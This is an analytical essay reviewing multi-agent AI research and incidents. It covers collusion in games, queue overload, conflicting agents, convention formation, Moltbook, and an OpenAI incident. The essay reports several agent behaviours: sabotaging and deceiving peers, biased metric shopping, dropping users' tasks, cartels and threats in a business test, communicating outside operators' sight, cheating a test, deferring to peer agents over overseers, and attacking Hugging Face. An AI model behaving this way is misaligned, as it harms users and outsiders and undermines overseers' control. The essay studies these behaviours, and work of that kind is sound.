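The instruction to win led to some of the acceptances. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models accepted and refused exactly as before.

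The experimenters also offered tools that were equally available to every player. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools accepted the fair ones at least 95% of the time, so they may accept almost anything offered in a game. Qwen accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones, which suggests that it took fairness into account. Claude refused both kinds, so its refusals are poor evidence that it objected to collusion in particular.

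The freedom to refuse an alliance sometimes protected the other players too. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as their partner for the hints in at least 95% of cases, and Claude always refused, so most of the alliances they sought never formed. In games between four small open-weight models, where alliances did form, members persistently outscored the players they had left out.

All of this behavior occurred in games where deceiving or obstructing rivals was normal play, so an agent that accepts a secret channel in a bluffing game might still refuse one in a real market.

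### A flooded queue

Agents can also harm each other without agreement or hostility. In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent the system 30 job requests per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A small number of agents can produce this much traffic. A program that sends 30 requests per second sends 108,000 per hour, so 22 of them would reach 2.4 million in just over an hour. Each agent had a reason to send requests often, because an agent that waited longer between requests would probably lose its place to one that didn't.

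*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach". Each agent's demand is reasonable given its own goal, but together the demands exceed the capacity, even though some division of the resource would have worked for everyone. The queue experiment clearly fits the first part of this definition. It's harder to tell whether a workable division existed, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that overuse a shared energy supply, handles this better by calculating whether a central planner could have sustained the supply.

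A simpler experiment shows how badly agents can do compared with chance. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), N agents each decide whether to use a resource that has room for only C of them. If each agent uses it with probability C/N, independently of the others, the expected number of users exactly matches the capacity. With three agents and room for one, the chance of overload is then

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27

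or about 26%. With four agents and room for two, it is about 31%. In the experiment, smaller models overloaded the resource 53.8% of the time and larger models 72.5% of the time.

One likely cause of the overloads is that agents make the same choice at the same time, a tendency that Anthropic also found in its team experiments. The larger models must also have chosen to use the resource too often, because three agents that always acted alike and used it a third of the time would overload it only a third of the time. Most of the models are old, and their prompts gave them personalities, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

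Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it warns that success depends on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. A limit on requests per agent would be simpler, if somebody has the authority to impose one. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can set the limit itself. When several organisations share an environment, they have to agree on it. On the open internet, there may be nobody to enforce it.

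### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Some goals conflict so directly that agents cannot compromise, as they could by taking turns in a queue. Anthropic based one experiment on a problem it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

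Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and defended their own, in some cases while disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent won by locking the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
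- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents typically reached a truce after they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. Many then apologised in notes to each other, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

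The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended and gives little information about how the agents behaved before that. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic comments that more capable models can take forceful action faster and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. An hour of sabotage on a machine that real customers depended on could do serious damage, even if the agent responsible later apologized.

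The experiment gave the agents more freedom than most experiments do. They could fight, talk, stop working or ask for help, and they had no assigned way of settling disputes. But the designers made a conflict almost inevitable by giving the agents incompatible goals and not telling them about each other. The agents' training to finish what a user asks for probably also made it harder for them to stop.

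In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 invented their own procedure, agreeing to test how fast the program ran in each language and let the winner keep the code base. The agent assigned to Rust expected to win such a test. It looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

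This is cooperation by the definition used here, since each losing agent gave up its own goal when it could have kept fighting. As a result, two users didn't get what they had asked for, and they had no part in the agreement. The truces in which agents asked for a human avoided this problem.

### Effects on outsiders

Cooperation among agents doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tend to cooperate both when they share a network and when they sell the same product, provided that they expect several rounds and the game isn't zero-sum. In the selling game, the agents choose how much to produce, so they cooperate by restricting supply, which raises prices for buyers. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) likewise uses the phrase "cooperative behavior" for sellers that divide up a market.

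The harm to outsiders can exceed the benefit to the group. In Lee's market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would raise the four sellers' combined profit by about 0.48. Under the standard formula for this kind of demand, buyers would lose about 0.66, including the loss to those who stop buying. The share of customers who buy nothing would rise from 1.7% to 23.7%.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with no shared reward did each other favours outside the intended workflow in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another. Because collusion includes cooperation that breaks the rules of the setting, as well as cooperation at an outsider's expense, an agent can collude while only trying to help.

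It is hard to say in general whether agents should be free to talk to each other. A private channel might have saved the agents in the queue from millions of useless requests, and communication helped some of the agents with incompatible instructions end their fights. But a private channel also helped the sellers fix their prices. A builder deciding whether to allow a channel needs to know who is affected by what the agents might agree on, and whether those people have any say in it.

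Training agents to handle one of these dangers can make another worse. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may also hold on to their current goal more stubbornly, making them harder for people to correct.

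## Populations of agents with no common task

Unlike agents that share a market or a queue, the agents in some experiments have no work of their own, or only have to pick a word. These populations can still develop structure, such as a shared convention, a few very well-connected members, or a split into separate communities.

### The naming game

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works because others make it too, like the choice of which hand to shake. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models form conventions by having them play the naming game, which researchers had already used with people. A typical population had 24 copies of one model, and the "names" were ten letters of the alphabet. The game runs as follows:

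1. The program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the ten letters in random order, along with a record of its last five interactions, which is empty at the start.
3. Each picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent learns what the other picked, which goes into its record, and the program draws a new pair.

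Agents that pick at random match one time in ten, so they score 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points on average. Once all agents use the same letter, they each score 100 in every interaction. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points but no information that it belonged to a population.

Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

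A simpler version with only two names, Q and M, shows how agents come to agree. Agents running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a name that had just matched and dropped one that had just failed. Two agents that fail to match therefore usually both switch names, and if they met again immediately, they would fail again about 95% of the time. Agents escape this loop by meeting other partners and by reacting differently to longer histories.

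A bias also appears in those longer histories. On their first move, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After two failures, an agent that had played Q and then M chose M next in 55% of cases, while an agent that had played M and then Q chose M in 85%. If the two names were interchangeable, the second figure would be 45%. As a result, populations agreed on M more often than on Q, although their members had started out unbiased. A tester could detect this bias in a single agent, but only by giving it the right history first.

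The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other name. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2, a majority. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The threshold also depended on which name the population had adopted. Llama 3.1 populations that started by agreeing on the weaker name abandoned it without any committed agents.

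The experimenters matched the pairs and rewarded agreement, so the interaction was compulsory. No agent could skip a turn, seek out a partner that had agreed with it before, or avoid one that hadn't. The choice of letter and its spread through the whole population were emergent, and neither earned any agent a bonus. The game is good evidence that agents can coordinate without a central authority, but it can't show whether they would have tried without the points.

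### Does the group choose, or the model?

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, varied the size of the population. Because running tens of thousands of language models would have cost too much, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and simulated populations from these probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs.

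In small populations, early chance events often determine which word the agents agree on. The effects of chance average out in larger populations, and above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The winning word is hard to predict from an agent's first choice. Single agents of all four models started with nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more preferred "gay".

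The winning word is emergent in the sense that nobody specified it and it arose from the agents' interactions. But in a large enough population of identical agents, the model's training and the rules of the game determine in advance which word wins. When 10,000 copies of one model agree, an observer learns a lot about that model but very little about what another population would do.

### A thousand agents and two options

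*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) studies agents that get no reward for agreeing. Half the agents start with one meaningless opinion, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the others' current opinions, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree or to follow the majority.

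Most of the ten models tended to follow it anyway. Let m be the difference between the two camps as a share of the group, so that m = 0.2 if 60% support the first option and 40% the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then roughly

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the "majority force". At β = 0, agents ignore the group and choose at random. At β = 1 and m = 0.2, the probability is about 60%, so the agents reproduce the existing split and the majority doesn't grow. At β = 3.75, the value that describes GPT-4 Turbo, it is about 82%, and a small lead quickly grows into a large one. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that line up with each other.

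For the whole group to agree, β must be well above 1. Even when everyone else holds the same opinion, an agent still picks the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β). If each of N agents is asked once, about N × e^(−2β) of them will dissent. This number falls below one when

β > ½ ln N

which requires a majority force of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger force, but for most models the force became weaker as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could reach agreement up to about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried.

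The preprint reports only one full run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, so the evidence at that size is weaker than the headlines suggested. It also compares the agents with people, whose informal groups are said to hold together up to about 200 members. This comparison is weak because the human limit concerns how many relationships a person can maintain, whereas these agents had no relationships and received every agent's opinion in a single list.

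The prompt also gave the agents some encouragement by calling the other agents "your friends". Other wordings, including one that said "people", barely changed how the more advanced models behaved. The meaning of the options mattered more. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that they did not reliably follow even a unanimous group.

In another simulation, the program repeatedly split 150 Llama agents into smaller groups until each group could agree. It divided a group whenever both opinions survived, so the agents did not choose to leave those they disagreed with.

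Unlike in the naming game, the agents here could disagree without penalty, though they still had to look at the list and answer. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study found only one basic requirement for teamwork, and that it doesn't prove agents are ready to collaborate on anything complicated. Following the majority can also be harmful, as in the hidden-profile tests, where groups chose the worse option because the widely shared facts favoured it.

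### How agents join Moltbook

Laboratory populations are small and short-lived compared with Moltbook, an online forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026 and attracted worldwide attention within days, as agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness and start a religion called Crustafarianism. Meta later acquired it.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent's owner runs OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps the agent working continuously on the owner's computer, and installs Moltbook as a "skill", a file of instructions. The agent registers with a single request to the site, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

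The skill file tells the agent to add a recurring task to its schedule. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. The checklist has the agent look at the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Agents earn nothing by taking part, but the instructions urge them to, with lines such as "communities need participation to thrive".

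An agent on Moltbook can ignore any post, answer whomever it likes, join any of thousands of communities, or stay silent without penalty. In these respects its interactions are much closer to voluntary than a turn in the naming game. But its owner decided that it would join, and it returns because it is following the checklist.

### Who answers whom

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. Among their findings:

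- Only 3.3% of the links from a commenter to another agent were returned. On human platforms, the figure is between 22% and 60%.
- 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own thread.
- In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply.
- Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds.
- A program that classifies arguments found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they responded to.

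The site's interface returned only some of the deeper replies, so the third figure may exaggerate how shallow the conversations were. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) also found low reciprocity in other data, about 1% for the first 12 days, but those data included only direct comments on posts, and at most 100 per post.

Attention and activity were also concentrated in very few accounts. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, found that a core of 0.9% of the 39,924 accounts they studied held a large share of the connections. The network stayed largely connected when they removed accounts at random, but broke apart when they removed the hubs, especially those that commented on many other accounts.

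The typical account in this dataset had written one comment, while the busiest had written 120,969, or almost 8% of the total. An account that active is probably a script. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in another dataset, often posting within a second of each other, before the platform intervened. Some of the hubs may therefore be spam operations rather than agents that others came to respect.

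This also weakens the main counterargument. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human communities, and Sodano and colleagues suggest that such patterns may not require human social behaviour. That could be true, but a few programs posting constantly while most accounts post once would also produce a very unequal distribution of activity.

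Whether Moltbook is fragmented depends on what counts as a connection. Price and colleagues linked agents that had posted in the same community. Because most agents had posted in a community called "general", nearly all agents were connected. When the researchers removed communities with more than 100 members, 804 agents remained, in 99 tight clusters.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) examined the network of comments between agents in a small sample of 3,050 posts. Ignoring the direction of comments, the network had only five separate pieces. It had 366 when two agents counted as part of the same piece only if a path of comments led from each to the other. The network's density implies that it contained only about 380 agents, so almost every agent was a piece of its own, which is another sign that comments were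 rarely returned.

### The 6.7% success rate

According to a widely repeated figure, agents on Moltbook succeeded at 6.7% of cooperative tasks. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for institutions to govern agents across the internet, cites Yee and Sharma for the figure and concludes that agents on the platform can coordinate, but not reliably. A later version of Yee and Sharma's work, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026), explains where the figure comes from.

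Nobody gave the agents any tasks. Yee and Koh started with 60,045 technical discussions and selected those with at least three agents, five comments, one technical keyword and a duration of 30 minutes. Only 164 qualified. They then gave each discussion a score between 0 and 1, made up of four parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum |
|---|---|
| The discussion contains code | 0.30 |
| Quality of the comments, judged by their length and emotional tone | 0.30 |
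| The code includes tests | 0.20 |
| The code is valid Python | 0.20 |

Eleven discussions scored at least 0.5, which counted as a success. A discussion without code can score at most 0.3, so it fails even if the agents solved somebody's problem in plain words. A discussion with any valid piece of Python reaches 0.5 for that alone, even if the code does nothing useful. The 6.7% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents solved problems, and *Governance by Design* relies on it too heavily when it proposes 25% and 50% as thresholds for more mature stages of agent society.

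Yee and Koh also found that the 164 discussions scored much worse than single-agent threads of similar length. They interpret this as an effect of having to coordinate, but acknowledge that the agents may have discussed harder problems together. The rarity of these discussions may be more informative than their scores. Even by these undemanding criteria, sustained technical discussion among several agents made up less than 0.3% of the technical threads.

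### Changing the checklist

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that Moltbook has the form of a social network without its function. It has profiles, votes, communities and followers, but votes hardly reflect quality, and 97.9% of agents never post in a community that matches their profile. To find out why, they used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare the agents' behaviour before and after each change to the files. The table shows four of the six changes.

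| Change in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on new agents, including 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February: no promotion of cryptocurrency in "general" | Such posts fell by 83%, but their share only fell from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| 25 February: a puzzle before posting, and looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160%, and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
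| About 1 March: new checklist | Posts per day fell by 48% |

They conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps in the recurring checklist but ignore general advice, such as to upvote good posts. "Whatever is in the executable heartbeat loop gets done," they write, referring to the checklist.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this. The March checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The checklist also included an instruction to upvote whatever the agent enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The researchers had four days of data after this change, so the effects might have grown later. But posting dropped immediately, and they attribute the drop to an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", which is advice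 and not a hard limit. Even the limits on new agents did not always hold, since newcomers averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, when the maximum was supposed to be three.

These are also simple before-and-after comparisons on a platform where the number and type of agents changed from week to week. Still, first-day activity fell so sharply after 8 February that the new rule is the most likely cause.

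The instruction files and spam explain why the "general" community contained 63.4% of all posts, a pattern that could otherwise suggest that agents naturally gather in one place. Every example of how to post in the instruction files used "general" as the destination. Spammers' automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts there.

The lack of relationships may also be partly due to design. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents had no memory between sessions, and for the first month the checklist didn't include looking for replies. Agents that can't remember earlier encounters will have trouble forming relationships, so I would not take Moltbook as evidence that agents are unwilling to build them.

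### How much was the owners' doing?

People can influence what happens on Moltbook in many ways. Owners write a file that describes their agent's personality, and they can tell the agent what to post. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found the database unprotected in the site's first days, which let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

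The number of people who owned the agents is unclear. Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and almost all of these were linked to exactly one agent. The counts cover different things, since most registered agents never posted and one person can hold several X accounts.

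Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents' own activity from activity prompted by their owners. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner will prompt it to post at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the mean interval. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li classed as influenced by humans. The rest were unclear.

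The security breach allowed a test of this method, because the site went offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, since owners who directed their agents closely would have been the first to notice.

But irregular timing doesn't always indicate a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, many of which acted more than once a minute. They attribute this to scripts that work in bursts. Owners still set up these scripts, but doing so is a different kind of influence from telling an agent to announce a new religion. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, because an owner can write the content of scheduled posts in advance.

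Li also traced six viral episodes, including the consciousness claims and the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six agents picked at random from those Li classified would have a 37% chance of including none of the 15.3% that were autonomous. Still, the finding means that nobody can cite these episodes as proof of what agents do by themselves.

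The objection about human influence therefore undermines the dramatic stories and any precise estimate of how much of the agents' behavior was spontaneous. It casts less doubt on the finding that agents rarely answered each other, because owners who wanted their agents to look sociable had reason to produce long conversations, yet there were very few.

Agents on Moltbook also achieved little beyond talk. Some discussions produced code, but the researchers did not check whether anyone used it. The most common practical activity was creating tokens.

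### Towns and runs without a task

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) names simulated societies, including Generative Agents (2023), as Moltbook's closest predecessors. Generative Agents simulated a town whose residents held a Valentine's Day party, and they seem much more sociable than Moltbook's agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the builders of such towns give agents goals, a memory and a social setting. These make social behaviour far more likely, and Moltbook's agents lacked most of them. The residents could decide whom to talk to and how to spend their day, but the builders created their personalities and the town. At least within the simulation, the residents also did more than talk, because they turned up at the party.

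In 2024, Takata and colleagues removed the assigned personalities. Their agents started out identical, with no memories, and exchanged messages in a simple simulated world. Over time the agents began to differ in behaviour and on personality tests, and to share hashtags and made-up facts. The researchers still set up the world and prompted the agents to send messages, and the agents produced little besides messages.

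A 2025 study by Szeider also removed the other agents, running single agents continuously with a memory but no objective. Some gave themselves projects, while others studied their own thinking or developed theories about their own nature. This is a useful comparison for Moltbook, where posts about consciousness impressed many people. If an agent will write about its own nature when it is alone, social interaction isn't needed to explain a forum full of such posts.

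## Agents that organised without being asked to, and the role of training

Agents on Moltbook mostly didn't talk to each other, though they were free to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents taking a security test started talking to each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within days they had coordinators, work assignments and rules for handling disputes. They cheated on the test, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

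Nobody asked these agents to organise, so the structure they built was emergent in the sense used so far. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and agents had already built a similar message board during training. It is therefore unclear how much of the structure these agents worked out in July and how much they had already learned.

### How the agents organised

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

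OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. By accident, many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these used a shared software service to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newcomer complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began sending assignments to particular agents, eventually hundreds of them. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more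 active.

Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to about half.

The agents also developed conventions for sharing resources. One agent could own a file, and others could post "HOLD", "STOP" or "VETO" to prevent an action. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. The agent with the copy looked up how a similar case had been handled by another agent and announced a countdown. It received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

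These conventions didn't always work. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead when none arrived. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had "ignored our pause requests".

The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and did receive messages. Some eight hours after that, a later agent inspected a peer's mailbox and deliberately copied the format. Copies of one model often make the same choice without influencing each other, but here some agents invented the mailbox convention separately and others learned it from their peers.

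The least expected behaviour was self-sacrifice. Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, and the results would mainly help other agents. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it. Another agent told it to "please honor commit". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

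### What the records leave uncertain

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for most of the analysis. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The estimate of the coordinator's share of assignments is especially rough because it compares counts from two different methods.

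It is also doubtful whether the coordination helped. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have, since some experiments required one agent to take a risk and others to receive the result. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination served the agents' goals and how much distracted from them. By 13 July, the group still hadn't found the general solution it was looking for. According to OpenAI, none of this work improved the agents' scores, and much of it was an attempt to satisfy a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

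Unlike agents in a pipeline, these agents could decline to take part, so their participation is more informative. OpenAI quotes some that left after reading the board, including one that called what it saw "clearly unethical". Such refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. But these agents had already chosen to stay on the board, so the figure doesn't show what a typical agent would have done.

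### Three explanations

An agent working on its own task has an obvious reason to ask for help, but much less reason to give help when doing so sets back its own work. At least three explanations could account for why these agents helped anyway.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on **group rewards**. Suppose that in training, several agents each had their own task but all received the sum of their scores. Training would then reinforce sacrifices that raised the others' scores by more than they lowered the agent's own, such as giving up a 0.4 chance of success in the earlier example. The habit could persist in a test where each agent had its own score. This explanation requires that agents had separate scores to give up in training, and a subagent that only reports to another agent, and never submits its own answer, doesn't have one.

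Another possibility is that the model learned **obedience to an orchestrator**. If training rewards subagents for the orchestrator's final result, they earn reward by doing whatever it asks, even if they don't understand how their part fits in. Such an agent might later treat a message from a peer as an assignment. Its compliance could look like altruism, even though the agent didn't consider whether anyone else would benefit.

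The third is that the agents had **a common obstacle** and were capable enough to see that cooperation would help them. A general solution would have worked for all of them, and sharing a discovery took little effort and might bring help in return. This needs no multi-agent training, but it leaves the problem of free riding, because an agent could read the board and use the solution without contributing.

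The explanations make different predictions:

| | Group rewards | Obedience | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does an agent help? | When others gain enough | When another agent assigns it work | When it expects to benefit |
| Does it help after finishing its own task? | Yes | Only if asked | No |
| Does it make a large sacrifice for a small group benefit? | No | Yes, if told to | No |
| Would agents without multi-agent training do the same? | No | No | Yes |

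More than one explanation could be correct. For instance, a shared obstacle might bring agents together, and a habit of obedience might then determine what they do for each other.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about training

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a tool that lets its models, in some training tasks, start a small number of subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information. OpenAI trained the internal research model partly to improve its ability to collaborate with other agents.

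In May, agents also began to communicate in training tasks where they were supposed to work alone. One left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts after the incident, it found that agents had in rare cases used improvised channels even when the collaboration tool was switched off. It also found that training had then reinforced this. The likely reason, according to Patel, is that talking to other agents and reaching the internet helped the model score higher.

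OpenAI cleared the first message board in early July, and agents built a new one within days. The agents could no longer read the old messages, so anything they retained from them must have been in the model itself. Arent's notes on a talk by two OpenAI researchers list the model's training and the earlier board among the three main factors in the incident.

OpenAI believes that the improvised communication "started due to generalization from multi-agent training". If so, OpenAI first designed a setting where working with other agents was useful. The agents then tried working together in parts of training where OpenAI had not intended this, and the training algorithm strengthened the habit because it worked.

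The evidence for the first stage is limited. OpenAI's statement rests on a review of transcripts, and the company has not published an experiment that removes the multi-agent training to see whether the behaviour disappears. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, while the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. This fits with training having reinforced such communication, but it does not show how it began.

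Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question either, because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded the origin of the behaviour in training. They mention only one researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions.

OpenAI's statement also doesn't distinguish between group rewards and obedience. The technical report says that collaboration was "beneficial" in training, but not whose result determined each agent's reward. The agents may have shared a reward, been rewarded for an orchestrator's result, or received individual rewards in tasks where exchanging information happened to help. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames subagent training for the agents' deference to each other. That is plausible, but more specific than what OpenAI wrote in either document.

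### Which explanation fits?

The shared obstacle explains very well which agents came to the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as any other task.

It also explains much of why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The model labelled 97 as hoping to learn about or gain access to the scoring system, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Nobody checked these labels closely, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what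 caused its behaviour.

The explanation accounts less well for what agents did once they were there. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear free riding and only a few explicit trades. In most cases, agents shared what they had found without any clear benefit to their own task. Some arranged for information to reach the board only after they had stopped running, when no one could help them in return.

A common obstacle might explain why agents that still needed the group contributed instead of free riding. The agents were mostly copies of one model, so each might reason that if it decided to free ride, the others would too. But this gives an agent no reason to help once it no longer needs the group. In an interview with Patel, Cotra says that a number of agents with solvable tasks were also on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that obtained the actual answer to its own task and then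 used it to confirm another agent's theory for everyone else. A common obstacle can't explain that help, though the agent may have given it because it took little effort.

There is good evidence that agents deferred to each other. One agent considering an experiment that would involve a sacrifice reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." New agents often took on part of the group's work without much thought about whether it would help them. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted that an action was authorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

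Obedience can't fully explain this behaviour, because some agent had to give the orders. The coordinator and the agent that founded the board both appointed themselves. Training with the collaboration tool might also explain this, since a model that learns to start subagents learns to delegate as well as to obey. But agents also vetoed proposals, ignored requests to wait and left the board. On 9 July, after one agent suggested a risky experiment, several others quickly tried it without being assigned to it. One of these early volunteers noted that the result would be useless to itself but would help the "shared pool".

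Such unprompted sacrifices are the best evidence for group rewards, but many volunteers gave up very little. They were often close to the end of their budgets, or believed they had already spoiled their own result. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about ending its run early, then agreed to do so under pressure from others because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent with so little to lose needs only slight concern for others to help them.

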